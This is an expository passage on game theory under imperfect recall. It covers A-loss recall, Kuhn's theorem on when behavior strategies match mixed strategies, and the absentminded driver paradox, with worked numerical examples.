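Some of these failures are milder than others. Kaneko and Kline (1995), in *Behavior strategies, mixed strategies and perfect recall*, introduced a condition called A-loss recall, under which a player may forget things only as a result of forgetting their own actions. Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, states it as follows. Take any two histories $x$ and $y$ in one of the player's information sets, and suppose that the path to $x$ includes action $c$ at an information set $v$. Then at least one of these must hold:

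1. the path to $y$ also includes $c$ at $v$;
2. there is an information set $w$ of the same player at which the paths to $x$ and $y$ take different actions.

Perfect recall requires condition 1 in every case, so it implies A-loss recall.

A-loss recall is easier to check with own sequences. If two histories in the same information set have different own sequences, the first entries where they differ must have the same information set but different actions. If those entries have different information sets, or if one sequence ends while the other continues, the player lacks A-loss recall.

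| What the player forgets | Example | First difference between own sequences | A-loss recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An own action | Forgetting version | L or R, both chosen at {∅} | Yes |
| An observation | Match nature | "continue" at {left} or at {right} | No |
| The order of events | Questions A and B | No entry, or an answer to the other question | No |
| Whether they were here before | Absentminded driver | No entry, or "continue" | No |

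Players with A-loss recall can also forget something they observed, provided that they forget an earlier action along with it. Suppose a player first chooses to work or rest, then chooses between two tasks only if they chose to work, and later remembers none of this. They no longer know whether they faced the choice of task, but they would know if they remembered whether they had chosen to work. This player has A-loss recall but not occurrence memory, a stricter condition due to Akira Okada that allows players to forget what they did at an information set but not whether they visited it.

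Under A-loss recall, players who remember their pure strategy can reconstruct everything else they have forgotten. If two of a player's own sequences first differ in the action taken at the same information set, no pure strategy can produce both. In the forgetting version, a player who knows they are following L-l knows that they chose L. In match nature, by contrast, a player who plans to continue in either case and guess "left" learns nothing about chance from that plan.

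The same reasoning covers a mixed strategy, since the player draws one pure strategy in advance and follows it. Kaneko and Kline proved that mixed strategies fully make up for the lack of perfect recall exactly when the player has A-loss recall. Kline's dissertation, *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games*, describes such players as able to play "as-if" they had perfect recall. Behavior strategies never fully make up for the loss. For example, a player in the forgetting version who chose L with probability 0.6 can remember that probability without knowing which action they took.

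### Turning other losses into forgotten actions

Gimbert and colleagues show that any game without absentmindedness can be converted into an equivalent game in which each player has A-loss recall. The games are equivalent in that every behavior strategy has the same expected payoff in both. Since fast algorithms exist for single-player games with A-loss recall, the conversion can help solve other games too.

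Sometimes changing the order of moves is enough. In one example, two partners, Alice and Bob, each choose heads or tails after a roll of a three-sided die numbered 0, 1 and 2. They win if their choices match on an even roll or differ on an odd one. Alice learns only whether the roll is a 2, and Bob sees neither the roll nor Alice's choice. If we treat the partners as one player, that player knows whether the roll is a 2 when choosing as Alice and forgets it when choosing as Bob.

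Bob knows nothing when he chooses, so he can choose first. If Alice then chooses without seeing what Bob did, the combined player no longer forgets anything about the die, only the action taken as Bob, so the game now has A-loss recall. The probability of each ending is a product of the same numbers in a different order, so the payoffs are unchanged. Gimbert and colleagues give an algorithm that determines whether reordering can give a game A-loss recall, in time proportional to the size of its tree. Reordering also works for the game with questions A and B, where the player can always answer A first.

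Reordering the moves alone cannot fix match nature, because a player who stops never guesses. But we can require the player to guess before chance moves, and then ignore the guess if the player stops. The player then sees which way chance went and decides whether to stop or continue, having forgotten only their own guess. The new game has eight endings instead of six, because each way of stopping now occurs once with the guess "left" and once with the guess "right". The probabilities of each such pair add up to the probability of that way of stopping in the original game, and both endings pay 2, so every behavior strategy earns the same as before.

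The general construction extends this idea by having the player choose an action for every information set in a fixed order, forgetting each choice as they go. With 20 information sets and two actions at each, the new tree has $2^{20}$ endings, more than a million. Smaller equivalent trees often exist, and Gimbert and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the smallest, but they also construct games where even the smallest is exponentially larger than the original.

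The method does not work for absentminded players. Without absentmindedness, each play visits an information set at most once, so a player's probability for an action enters the reach probability of an ending at most once. An absentminded driver who exits with probability $p$ at each intersection takes the second exit with probability $(1-p)p = p - p^2$. The square appears because the driver uses the same probability twice. In a game with A-loss recall, the probability of an outcome is a sum of products in which $p$ appears at most once, so it cannot match $p - p^2$.

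## When is randomizing move by move as good as randomizing once in advance?

A player with perfect recall can achieve the same results by randomizing move by move as by randomizing once in advance. Kuhn proved this in 1953, and his theorem is a large part of why game theorists usually assume perfect recall. The assumption lets them work with behavior strategies, which randomize move by move and are much shorter to write down, at no loss.

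Two strategies of a player are equivalent if they give every ending the same probability, whatever the other players do. Since reach probabilities split into separate parts, it is enough that the player's own part is the same at every ending. Hillas and Kvasov, in *Backward Induction in Games without Perfect Recall* (2018), divide the theorem into two claims:

- If no play of the game visits any of a player's information sets twice, every behavior strategy of that player has an equivalent mixed strategy.
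- If a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy of that player has an equivalent behavior strategy.

Perfect recall rules out absentmindedness, so a player who has it satisfies both conditions, even if the other players lack it. Kuhn proved the claim about mixed strategies. In a 1952 memorandum, Thompson credits the claim about behavior strategies to Norman Dalkey, while Hillas and Kvasov find it almost implicit in Kuhn's paper and credit Isbell (1957) with the formal proof.

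### Making all the draws in advance

A player can turn a behavior strategy into a mixed one by making every draw before the game starts. The player draws an action for each information set, including those that play may never reach, writes the results in a list, and follows the list. The list is a pure strategy, so drawing it at random is a mixed strategy. A pure strategy $s$ gets the weight

$$w(s) = \prod_{I} b(s(I)\mid I),$$

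where $I$ runs over the player's information sets, $s(I)$ is the action that $s$ chooses at $I$, and $b$ gives the probabilities in the behavior strategy.

In the remembering version of the small tree with $p = 0.6$, $q_L = 0.5$ and $q_R = 0.2$, the player draws L-ll with probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06 and L-lr with probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. Both lead to the ending Ll, so Ll has probability 0.3, the same as $p\,q_L$. The draw for the move after R doesn't affect this total, because its two probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8, add up to 1. Sakos shows that the same cancellation happens at every ending in any game with perfect recall. The probabilities at each information set off the path add up to 1, which leaves the product of the probabilities on the path.

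The argument holds even if the player forgets, as long as each draw is used at most once. In the forgetting version, a player with $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$ can draw one of four plans in advance, choosing L-l and L-r with probability 0.3 each, and R-l and R-r with probability 0.2 each.

The absentminded driver cannot reproduce move-by-move randomization by drawing a list of actions at random in advance. Both intersections are in the same information set, so they share one entry on the list, and a driver who follows it never continues at the first and exits at the second, as a driver who randomizes at each intersection sometimes does. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger report that Ritzberger proved in 2001 that in finite games every behavior strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy exactly when no player is absentminded.

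### Spreading one draw over the whole game

Converting a mixed strategy to a behavior strategy is harder, because a single draw made in advance can link a player's choices at different moves. If player 1 in Kuhn poker uses a mixed strategy, we can group the 64 pure strategies by what they prescribe for the queen and add up the probabilities in each group.

| Prescription for the queen | Total weight |
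|---|---|
| Check, then call a bet | 0.3 |
| Check, then fold to a bet | 0.6 |
| Bet (and call a bet after checking) | 0.1 |
| Bet (and fold to a bet after checking) | 0 |

The instructions in parentheses never come into play, because a player who bets does not get to the second decision.

The equivalent behavior strategy checks with probability 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. Of this 0.9, strategies that go on to call have weight 0.3, so Player 1 should call with probability 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. The probability of checking and then calling is then 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, as in the mixed strategy. Calling with probability 0.4, the total weight of all strategies that include the instruction to call, would be too often, because a quarter of that weight belongs to strategies that never face the decision.

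The general recipe works the same way. Let $W(I)$ be the total weight of the pure strategies that take all the player's earlier actions on the way to an information set $I$, and let $W(I,a)$ be the weight of those that also choose action $a$ at $I$. Then

$$b(a \mid I) = \frac{W(I,a)}{W(I)}.$$

The recipe makes sense only if the player's earlier actions on the way to $I$ are the same for every history in $I$. Perfect recall guarantees this, since all the histories in $I$ then have the same own sequence. The same pure strategies are therefore compatible with each of them, so $W(I)$ is a single number, whichever history play has reached.

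It remains to check that the probabilities multiply correctly. Take any ending, and let the player's information sets on the path to it be $I_1, \dots, I_m$, where the player takes actions $a_1, \dots, a_m$. All pure strategies are compatible with $I_1$, because the player has not yet moved, so $W(I_1) = 1$. The strategies compatible with $I_2$ are those that choose $a_1$ at $I_1$, so $W(I_2) = W(I_1,a_1)$. In the same way, $W(I_3) = W(I_2,a_2)$, and so on along the path. The player's part of the reach probability under the behavior strategy is therefore

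$$\frac{W(I_1,a_1)}{1}\cdot\frac{W(I_2,a_2)}{W(I_1,a_1)}\cdots\frac{W(I_m,a_m)}{W(I_{m-1},a_{m-1})} = W(I_m,a_m).$$

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving the total weight of the pure strategies that take all of the player's actions on the path. This weight is the player's contribution to the path's probability under the mixed strategy.

If $W(I) = 0$, the recipe would divide by zero, so the player can instead use any probabilities at $I$. The choice doesn't matter, because some earlier action on the way to $I$ has probability zero.

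*Quantum Coordination without Conditioning under Restricted Information* (2026) relates the theorem to the chain rule of probability, which says that the probability of a series of events is the product of each event's probability given all the earlier ones. A player with perfect recall can apply this rule directly, because at each information set the player knows everything they have done so far.

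Kuhn's theorem also implies that every finite game with perfect recall has an equilibrium in behavior strategies. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. If each player replaces their mixed strategy with an equivalent behavior strategy, the probability of each ending stays the same. No player gains a new profitable deviation, because every behavior strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy.

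### The recipe on the forgetting tree

If the forgetting player tosses a fair coin beforehand and plays L-l on heads and R-r on tails, the game ends at Ll half the time and at Rr half the time, never at Lr or Rl. Applying the recipe anyway gives $p = 1/2$ for the first move. It also gives $q = 1/2$, because both pure strategies reach the set {L, R} and one of them chooses l there. A player who draws separately with these probabilities reaches each of the four endings a quarter of the time, so the two moves don't match in half of all plays.

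The recipe fails because the strategies in the mixture that reach L all play l, while those that reach R all play r. A behavior strategy would need to play l with probability 1 at L and 0 at R, but it must use the same probability $q$ at both.

No other choice of $p$ and $q$ works either. Under any behavior strategy, the probabilities of Ll and Rr multiply to $pq(1-p)(1-q)$, and so do the probabilities of Lr and Rl. Under the coin toss, the first product is 1/4 and the second is 0. A mixed strategy in this tree has an equivalent behavior strategy exactly when the two products are equal. Most mixed strategies don't meet this condition, because a mixed strategy here has three free weights, with the fourth fixed by the total, while a behavior strategy has only two numbers.

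Theorists disagree about whether a forgetful player should be able to use the coin toss. Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016), in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, observe that such a mixed strategy lets players condition their actions on information they are supposed to have forgotten. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) concludes that behavior strategies are the natural choice when players forget, because a mixed strategy implicitly assumes memory. That is persuasive for a single person, since it would be odd for someone who cannot remember a move made a moment ago to remember a coin toss from before the game. It is less persuasive for a team, whose members can toss a coin and each note the result before they separate. For teams, Carminati and colleagues interpret a mixed strategy as a plan that teammates coordinate before play and a behavior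 strategy as one in which each member randomizes alone.

A player who faces only chance loses nothing by giving up mixed strategies. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs of the pure strategies it mixes, so at least one of them does as well. Mixed strategies matter when the player has an opponent and needs to be unpredictable.

### Why perfect recall is necessary

As in the forgetting tree, whenever a player lacks perfect recall and each history offers at least two actions, some mixed strategy of that player has no equivalent behavior strategy. Thompson proved this in 1952, and Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, note that Kuhn's 1953 paper also contains a proof. They add that major textbooks usually prove only that perfect recall is sufficient, as do Kuhn's own lecture notes.

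The proof generalizes the coin toss. Suppose a player is not absentminded but lacks perfect recall. Then some information set $I$ contains two histories, $x$ and $y$, such that the player took some action $c$ on the way to $x$ but not on the way to $y$. Consider two pure strategies:

- "Aim for $x$" takes the player's actions leading to $x$, including $c$, and chooses action $a$ at $I$.
- "Aim for $y$" takes the player's actions leading to $y$, chooses something other than $c$ where $c$ is available, and chooses a different action $a'$ at $I$.

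The player tosses a coin to pick either "aim for $x$" or "aim for $y$". The player then never chooses $a'$ at $x$, because "aim for $x$" prescribes $a$ there and "aim for $y$" never leads to $x$.

An equivalent behavior strategy would have to give positive probability to each action leading to $x$, since the coin toss sometimes leads there, and to $a'$ at $I$, since the coin toss sometimes leads to $y$ and then $a'$. But it randomizes independently at each information set, so the player would sometimes reach $x$ and choose $a'$, which never happens under the coin toss.

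Perfect recall is therefore necessary for every mixed strategy to have an equivalent behavior strategy. Without it, some mixed strategies, including all the pure ones, still have equivalents. Thompson also studied a weaker requirement. He called a game's structure (the game without its payoffs) solvable by behavior strategies if, whatever the payoffs, every group of players can guarantee itself as much with behavior strategies as with mixed ones. The forgetting version is solvable because its only player can reach any ending with a pure strategy, and so can guarantee the payoff of the best ending, which no mixed strategy can exceed. Thompson proved that a structure is solvable exactly when there is a structure with perfect recall in which every group can guarantee itself the same amount, whatever the payoffs.

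### A game with an opponent

Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues describe a small game in which behavior strategies are much worse than mixed ones (*A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall*, 2009). They included it as a warning about their own method, which used games with imperfect recall to build poker programs.

Player 1 picks left or right and shows the choice to player 2. Player 2 can abstain and lose 1 point, or continue. If player 2 continues, they forget which side player 1 picked and must then name it. A correct answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 10. Player 1's payoff is the negative of player 2's. The game resembles match nature, with an opponent in place of chance.

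Player 2 never answers wrongly if they continue only after right and always answer "right", or continue only after left and always answer "left". Here are player 2's payoffs from these and some other strategies.

| Player 2's strategy | Player 1 picks left | Player 1 picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | −1 | −1 |
| Continue only after right, answer "right" | −1 | 2 |
| Continue only after left, answer "left" | 2 | −1 |
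| Toss a coin beforehand between the two careful strategies | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Continue half the time after either side, answer at random | −5/2 | −5/2 |

The coin toss guarantees player 2 an average of 1/2. The last row shows the behavior strategy that the recipe produces from this mixed strategy. It has the same probabilities at each information set, but player 2 now answers wrongly half the time after continuing.

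The most a behavior strategy can guarantee player 2 is −1. Suppose player 2 answers "left" with probability $g$. After left, continuing earns on average $2g - 10(1-g) = 12g - 10$, which beats the −1 from abstaining only if $g$ is greater than 3/4. After right, continuing earns $2 - 12g$, which beats −1 only if $g$ is less than 1/4. Both cannot be true, so there is always at least one side after which player 2 can do no better than −1, and player 1 can pick that side every time.

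Player 1 can hold player 2 to an average of 1/2, but no lower, by picking each side half the time. Player 2's best replies are then the two careful strategies, each of which earns −1 half the time and 2 the other half. If player 1 favors one side, player 2 can average more than 1/2 with the careful strategy that answers with that side.

The game has no equilibrium in behavior strategies. In such an equilibrium, player 1 would choose the side that is worse for player 2, who would earn at most −1. But whatever player 1 does, one of the careful strategies earns player 2 at least 1/2, so player 2 would gain by switching to it. Waugh and colleagues point out that this does not contradict Nash's theorem, which is about mixed strategies. The game has a mixed equilibrium, in which both players toss a fair coin and player 2 averages 1/2.

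### Deviating in two places at once

Hillas and Kvasov analyze another game without an equilibrium in behavior strategies, a slight modification of one that Kuhn studied in 1953. Chance selects one of the two players with equal probability. That player can either stop and lose 1 to the other, or go on. If they go on, player 1 makes the last move without knowing who was selected. Player 1 either rewards the selected player, who then wins 2 from the other, or punishes them, and they lose 2 to the other. If player 1 was the one selected, they must have forgotten it by then.

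Player 1's average payoffs are as follows.

| Player 1's strategy | Player 2 goes on if selected | Player 2 stops if selected |
|---|---|---|
| Go on, reward | 0 | 3/2 |
| Go on, punish | 0 | −1/2 |
| Stop, reward | −3/2 | 0 |
| Stop, punish | 1/2 | 0 |

It makes sense for player 1 to go on only when planning to reward, and to stop only when planning to punish. In the game's single mixed equilibrium, player 1 plays "go on, reward" with probability 1/4 and "stop, punish" with probability 3/4, and averages 3/8 whatever player 2 does. With a behavior strategy, player 1 cannot link the two choices. If player 1 goes on with probability $g$ and rewards with probability $s$, the average payoff is $\tfrac12(1-g)(1-4s)$ when player 2 goes on and $\tfrac12 g(4s-1)$ when player 2 stops. These payoffs can't both be positive, so player 1 can guarantee only 0.

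Hillas and Kvasov use a short general argument to show that no equilibrium in behavior strategies exists. In such an equilibrium, no player would gain by switching to a pure strategy, so the equivalent mixed strategies would also form an equilibrium. But the only mixed equilibrium uses a strategy that has no equivalent behavior strategy.

They trace the problem to the definition of equilibrium, which gives players more freedom when they deviate than when they follow their equilibrium strategy. Suppose player 1 goes on and rewards, and player 2 goes on, so that player 1 averages 0. If different people made player 1's two moves, neither could gain by changing their own. Changing only the first move would lower the average to −3/2, and changing only the last would leave it at 0. But a single player can change both, and so stop and punish, which averages 1/2. If we allow only one move to change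 at a time, this game does have equilibria. That definition suits a team whose members cannot coordinate, but it counts a poor combination of moves as an equilibrium whenever no single change improves it.

### What mixed strategies can make up for

In the game of Waugh and colleagues, player 2 can guarantee only 1/2 even with a mixed strategy, while a player 2 who remembered the side would always answer correctly and earn 2. Kaneko and Kline show in *Behavior strategies, mixed strategies and perfect recall* that mixed strategies fully make up for a player's forgetting exactly when the player has A-loss recall. Player 2 lacks it because player 2 forgets something player 1 did.

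Čermák and colleagues prove a version of this by comparing a game with its coarsest perfect recall refinement, which splits each information set only as far as needed to group histories with the same own sequence. The refinement of the forgetting version is the remembering version. If players have A-loss recall, their pure strategies have the same effects in the original game as in the refinement, so their mixed strategies do too. For example, the forgetting player can match the remembering player's earlier probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.32 for the four endings by drawing L-l, L-r, R-l and R-r with those probabilities.

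A player needs perfect recall to replace every mixed strategy with a behavior strategy, but a player who uses mixed strategies needs only A-loss recall to do everything a player with perfect recall could do.

A-loss recall does not make behavior strategies sufficient. To see this, add an opponent to the forgetting tree who observes nothing and guesses whether the ending is Ll or Rr. If the two moves don't match, the player loses 3. If they do, the player loses 1 when the guess is right and wins 1 when it is wrong. Tossing a coin before play to choose between L-l and R-r guarantees the player an average of 0. A behavior strategy can guarantee at most −1, for instance by always playing L-l. Randomizing evenly at both moves would keep the opponent from predicting the ending, but the moves would then fail to match half the time, for an average of −3/2.

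Čermák and colleagues showed that a two-player game with A-loss recall has an equilibrium in behavior strategies if and only if its refinement has an equilibrium in which players act the same way at any information sets that the original game merges. The guessing game's refinement has no such equilibrium. The player's only equilibrium strategy there is to choose L half the time and then play l after L and r after R, which treats the two histories differently. Without A-loss recall, the condition is still sufficient but no longer necessary. Čermák and colleagues give an example where the only equilibrium of the original game is not an equilibrium of the refinement.

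### Infinite games and unaware players

Kuhn proved the theorem for finite games. When players can choose from infinitely many actions, even defining a mixed strategy takes more care. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger illustrate this with a bargaining game in which player 1 offers any split of a sum, represented by a number from 0 to 1, and player 2 accepts or rejects it. Some sets of numbers are so irregular that they have no well-defined length. If player 2 accepts exactly the offers in such a set and player 1 picks an offer uniformly at random, the probability of agreement is undefined.

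Robert Aumann avoided the problem in 1964 by defining a mixed strategy as a rule that turns the outcome of a random device into a pure strategy. He used this definition to prove that perfect recall is sufficient in games that may go on forever, although the equivalent behavior strategy may depend on what the opponents do. Schwarz proved in 1974 that perfect recall is also necessary.

Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, prove both directions for continuous action sets without using a tree. They describe a player as a collection of agents, one for each decision, and specify which events each agent can observe. A strategy may depend only on those events, which excludes irregular strategies like the one in the bargaining game. A player who makes a series of decisions has perfect recall if each agent knows all the player's earlier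 actions and everything the previous agent knew.

Foo and Schipper extend the theorem to games in which players may be unaware of some possible actions. Perfect recall in these games also requires that players never lose awareness of something they once considered. This is not enough to ensure that every mixed strategy can be replaced by randomizing move by move, because players who are unaware of what really happened may invent a false past to explain their current position. Foo and Schipper therefore add a condition that rules out such delusions. With that condition, perfect recall is sufficient, but it is necessary only if a player's awareness stays constant along each path of play. Foo and Schipper also find mixed strategies less convincing in this setting, because players cannot draw in advance from strategies that involve actions they have not yet thought of.

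## What happens when play can pass through the same information set twice?

The standard example of play that returns to the same information set is Piccione and Rubinstein's absentminded driver, who cannot tell one intersection from the next. The driver sits in a bar, planning the trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, for a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, for a payoff of 4. A driver who passes both spends the night at a motel, for a payoff of 1.

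People face similar choices at home. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013) mention in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* that two of their mothers take daily blood pressure pills and often cannot remember whether they have taken that day's.

### Why randomizing can pay

The driver has two pure strategies, and neither gets the driver home. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1, so the best pure strategy is to continue and sleep at the motel.

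A behavior strategy sometimes does. If the driver exits with probability $p$ at each intersection, the trip ends at the first exit with probability $p$, at home with probability $(1-p)p$ and at the motel with probability $(1-p)^2$. The average payoff is

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + (1-p)^2 = 1 + 2p - 3p^2.$$

| Exit probability | First exit (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
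| 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best exit probability is 1/3, which earns 4/3.

Acting the same way at both intersections here means using the same probability at each, with independent draws, so the driver may continue at the first and exit at the second. A driver who instead tossed one fair coin in the bar and followed the result at both intersections would earn 0 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 1/2, compared with 5/4 from tossing a fair coin separately at each intersection.

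Isbell showed in 1957 that the player in a single-player game without absentmindedness never gains by randomizing. This is because every behavior strategy in such a game has an equivalent mixed strategy, and no mixed strategy does better than the best pure one, as explained in the previous section.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove a converse. In any game with absentmindedness, some play includes two different actions at the same information set. If that play has a payoff of 1 and every other play has a payoff of 0, every pure strategy has an expected payoff of 0, but any behavior strategy that gives every action some probability has a positive expected payoff.

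*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives a practical example in which a company installs software on many people's phones to find out what content to recommend. The phones cannot contact one another during the day. If the software follows a pure strategy, every phone shows the same content and the company learns very little. The company learns more if each phone randomizes.

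### What should the driver believe at an intersection?

Earlier, we computed a player's beliefs by dividing each history's reach probability by the total for its information set. This is Bayes' rule when play visits the set at most once. Piccione and Rubinstein keep the formula for absentminded players but interpret the result as the share of visits to the set that occur at each history.

Suppose the driver makes 300 trips and exits with probability 1/3 at each intersection. All 300 trips reach the first intersection and about 200 reach the second, for about 500 visits in total. At an intersection, the driver should therefore assign probability 300/500 = 3/5 to being at the first. The probabilities of reaching the two intersections add up to 5/3, which is more than 1 because one trip can reach both.

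A different rule counts each trip once and divides it equally among its visits. The 100 trips that visit only the first intersection count fully toward it, and the other 200 count half toward each intersection. The first intersection's share is therefore 200 of 300, or 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein adopt the share of visits but also find this rule reasonable.

Philosophers have the same disagreement about the Sleeping Beauty problem. A coin toss decides whether a person wakes once or twice, and on waking they do not remember any earlier waking. They are then asked how likely it is that the coin landed on the side that means a single waking. "Thirders" count wakings and answer 1/3, while "halfers" answer 1/2.

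Piccione and Rubinstein show how a halfer in a problem of this form can lose money. At each waking, someone offers a bet that pays $1.10 if the coin toss led to one waking and costs $1 if it led to two. The halfer expects to gain five cents and accepts. But if the toss led to two wakings, the halfer accepts twice and loses $2, so the halfer loses 45 cents on average.

The loss depends on the halfer judging each bet separately. A halfer who realized that accepting now means accepting at every waking would compute $\tfrac12 \times 1.10 - \tfrac12 \times 2$, an expected loss of 45 cents, and refuse. So a rule for beliefs needs a matching assumption about how many visits a decision covers, as it does in the driver's problem.

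### The conflict between plan and action

If the driver cannot randomize, the best plan is to continue at both intersections, so an intersection the driver reaches is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now earns 0 or 4, an average of 2, while continuing to the motel earns 1. The driver therefore wants to abandon the plan, although preferences have not changed and the driver always knew that an intersection would come. But a driver who would exit at every intersection must be at the first one, where continuing is better.

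The conflict remains when the driver can randomize. Suppose the plan is to exit with probability 1/3, and at an intersection the driver considers a new exit probability $r$, to be used now and at any later intersection. If this is the first intersection, $r$ earns $1 + 2r - 3r^2$. If it is the second, it earns $4r + (1-r) = 1 + 3r$. With the belief of 3/5, the average is

$$\tfrac35(1+2r-3r^2) + \tfrac25(1+3r) = 1 + \tfrac{12}{5}r - \tfrac95 r^2.$$

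This expected payoff is largest at $r = 2/3$, where it equals 9/5. Keeping the exit probability at 1/3 gives 8/5. But a driver who left the bar planning to exit with probability 2/3 would have an expected payoff of only $V(2/3) = 1$.

We can also look for a plan that the driver would not want to change in this way. Under a plan to exit with probability $p$, a share $1/(2-p)$ of all visits are to the first intersection, and the best new exit probability turns out to be

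$$r = \frac{5-3p}{6}.$$

This equals $p$ only when $p = 5/9$. A driver who follows that plan earns 32/27, or about 1.19, less than the driver would earn by flipping a fair coin at each intersection.

The apparent gain from switching to an exit probability of 2/3 comes entirely from the second intersection. A driver there has already passed the first with the old plan's low exit probability, and now does better with a high one. But a driver who switches at every intersection will already have switched at the first, and so will often not reach the second. The dispute is mainly about whether the driver should take this into account.

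### Changing one visit or all of them

Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a "modified multiself approach", which treats the driver at each intersection as a separate self. When considering a change, each self assumes that the other will follow the original plan regardless of what it does now.

Suppose the plan is again to exit with probability 1/3.

- Exiting now earns 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, for an average of $\tfrac35 \cdot 0 + \tfrac25 \cdot 4 = \tfrac85$.
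- Continuing now earns 1 at the second intersection. At the first, it leads to the second, where the other self exits with probability 1/3, which is worth $\tfrac13 \cdot 4 + \tfrac23 \cdot 1 = 2$. The average is $\tfrac35 \cdot 2 + \tfrac25 \cdot 1 = \tfrac85$.

The two actions are equally good, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Exiting now would be better if the other self exited less often, and continuing would be better if it exited more often, so 1/3 is the only stable probability of exiting. This result depends on the belief of 3/5. With the belief of 2/3 that comes from splitting trips, exiting would be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3.

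Later work calls a plan that passes this test a causal decision theory equilibrium. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it brings about, and an action at one intersection does not bring about the same action at the other. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, define the equilibrium for any single-player game. At an information set $I$, the player considers taking action $a$ this one time and following the strategy $\sigma$ at every other visit, including other visits to $I$. The value of doing so is

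$$\sum_{h \in I} \pi(h)\, U(\sigma \mid ha),$$

where $\pi(h)$ is the reach probability of $h$ and $U(\sigma \mid ha)$ is the expected payoff after action $a$ at $h$. The strategy is an equilibrium if, at every information set, it uses only actions for which this sum is as large as possible. For the driver, both actions give 8/3, which is the 8/5 above multiplied by the 5/3 visits that an average trip makes.

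The sum is also the partial derivative of the player's expected payoff with respect to the probability of $a$ at $I$. An equilibrium is therefore a strategy that no small change improves to first order. Every optimal strategy is an equilibrium, but so are some poor strategies, because improving on them may require changes at several information sets at once. Equilibria are, however, easier to compute than optimal strategies.

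Tewolde and colleagues also study an equilibrium based on evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about other things, including what the same player does elsewhere. A driver who exits with probability $r$ at one intersection would presumably do the same at the other, so the driver evaluates $r$ as if it applied to both and adjusts beliefs about which intersection this is to match. If each trip counts once, as halfers recommend, the value of $r$ at an intersection is $V(r)$, so 1/3 is again best. In games without absentmindedness, the causal and evidential equilibria coincide.

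Thirder beliefs give a different answer if the driver adjusts them to match each $r$. Milano and Perea (2024) argue for this combination in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, and it gives an exit probability of $2 - \sqrt{7/3}$, or about 0.47. A commenter on a LessWrong post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver* derived the same answer but rejected it because it counts a trip past both intersections twice, although the driver receives its payoff only once.

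| A new choice applies to | Belief about the position | Stable exit probability | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| This visit only | Share of visits under the old plan | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| This visit and later ones | Share of visits under the old plan | 5/9 | 1.19 |
| Both intersections | Share of visits under the new choice | about 0.47 | 1.28 |
| Both intersections | Each trip counted once, under the new choice | 1/3 | 1.33 |

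### Is there a paradox?

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, concluded that the plan made in the bar is consistent with the driver's reasoning at an intersection. They hold that a driver at one intersection can determine the action only there, and knows that the same reasoning applies at the other. These two requirements lead to the single-visit test, which the plan passes.

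In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) address a related oddity, that probabilities can change without new information. A passenger rides in a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each of two indistinguishable intersections. At the start, the chance of passing both is 1/4. At an intersection it is 1/3, even though the passenger was certain from the start of reaching one. Suppose tickets cost $30 and pay $100 if the car passes both. The passenger should refuse a ticket at the start, where it loses $5 on average, and buy one at each intersection, where it gains $3.33 on average.

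This is consistent because a passenger who buys at every intersection holds two tickets when the car gets past the first intersection and one when it exits there. The total gain averages $5 per trip. Under the optimal plan, the driver's valuation of the trip likewise rises from 4/3 in the bar to 8/5 at an intersection, because trips that get past the first intersection count twice among visits.

Such shifts can also occur without absentmindedness. Suppose chance picks one of three routes with equal probability. Route A passes only a red sign, route B only a blue sign, and route C the red sign and then the blue one. On route C, the passenger forgets the red sign before reaching the blue one. At the start, the passenger assigns route C probability 1/3. The passenger is certain to see a sign, and on seeing either one assigns route C probability 1/2. Aumann and colleagues give an example with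 the same probabilities.

Itzhak Gilboa argued in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* that theorists can and should describe decision problems so that no path visits an information set twice. In Gilboa's version, the driver becomes two agents with the same interests, and chance decides which of them acts at the first intersection. Neither agent moves twice. In the only equilibrium where both behave alike, each agent exits with probability 1/3.

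But Gilboa's game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. The pair gets home whenever chance puts the agent who continues at the first intersection, so the average payoff is 2. Piccione and Rubinstein object that no strategy in the original problem earns that much. They also object that dividing the driver into two agents rules out by definition any control over his future actions, when whether he has such control is the point in dispute. In an experiment by Huck and Müller (2002), pairs of people learned to play this equilibrium over repeated rounds.

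Piccione and Rubinstein do not defend 5/9 as the right answer. In their first paper, they say that a driver who can commit should obviously follow the plan made in the bar. They find both ways of reasoning at the intersection plausible and neither universally valid. Critics had found it mysterious that a driver's choice now could control a later one. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it is just as mysterious why a driver should regard a change of action as a one-time event when identical circumstances may come up again.

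They also think the paradox is strongest when the driver cannot randomize, since a random device may not be available. In that case the single-visit test has no solution, because a driver who always continues would rather exit, and one who always exits would rather continue.

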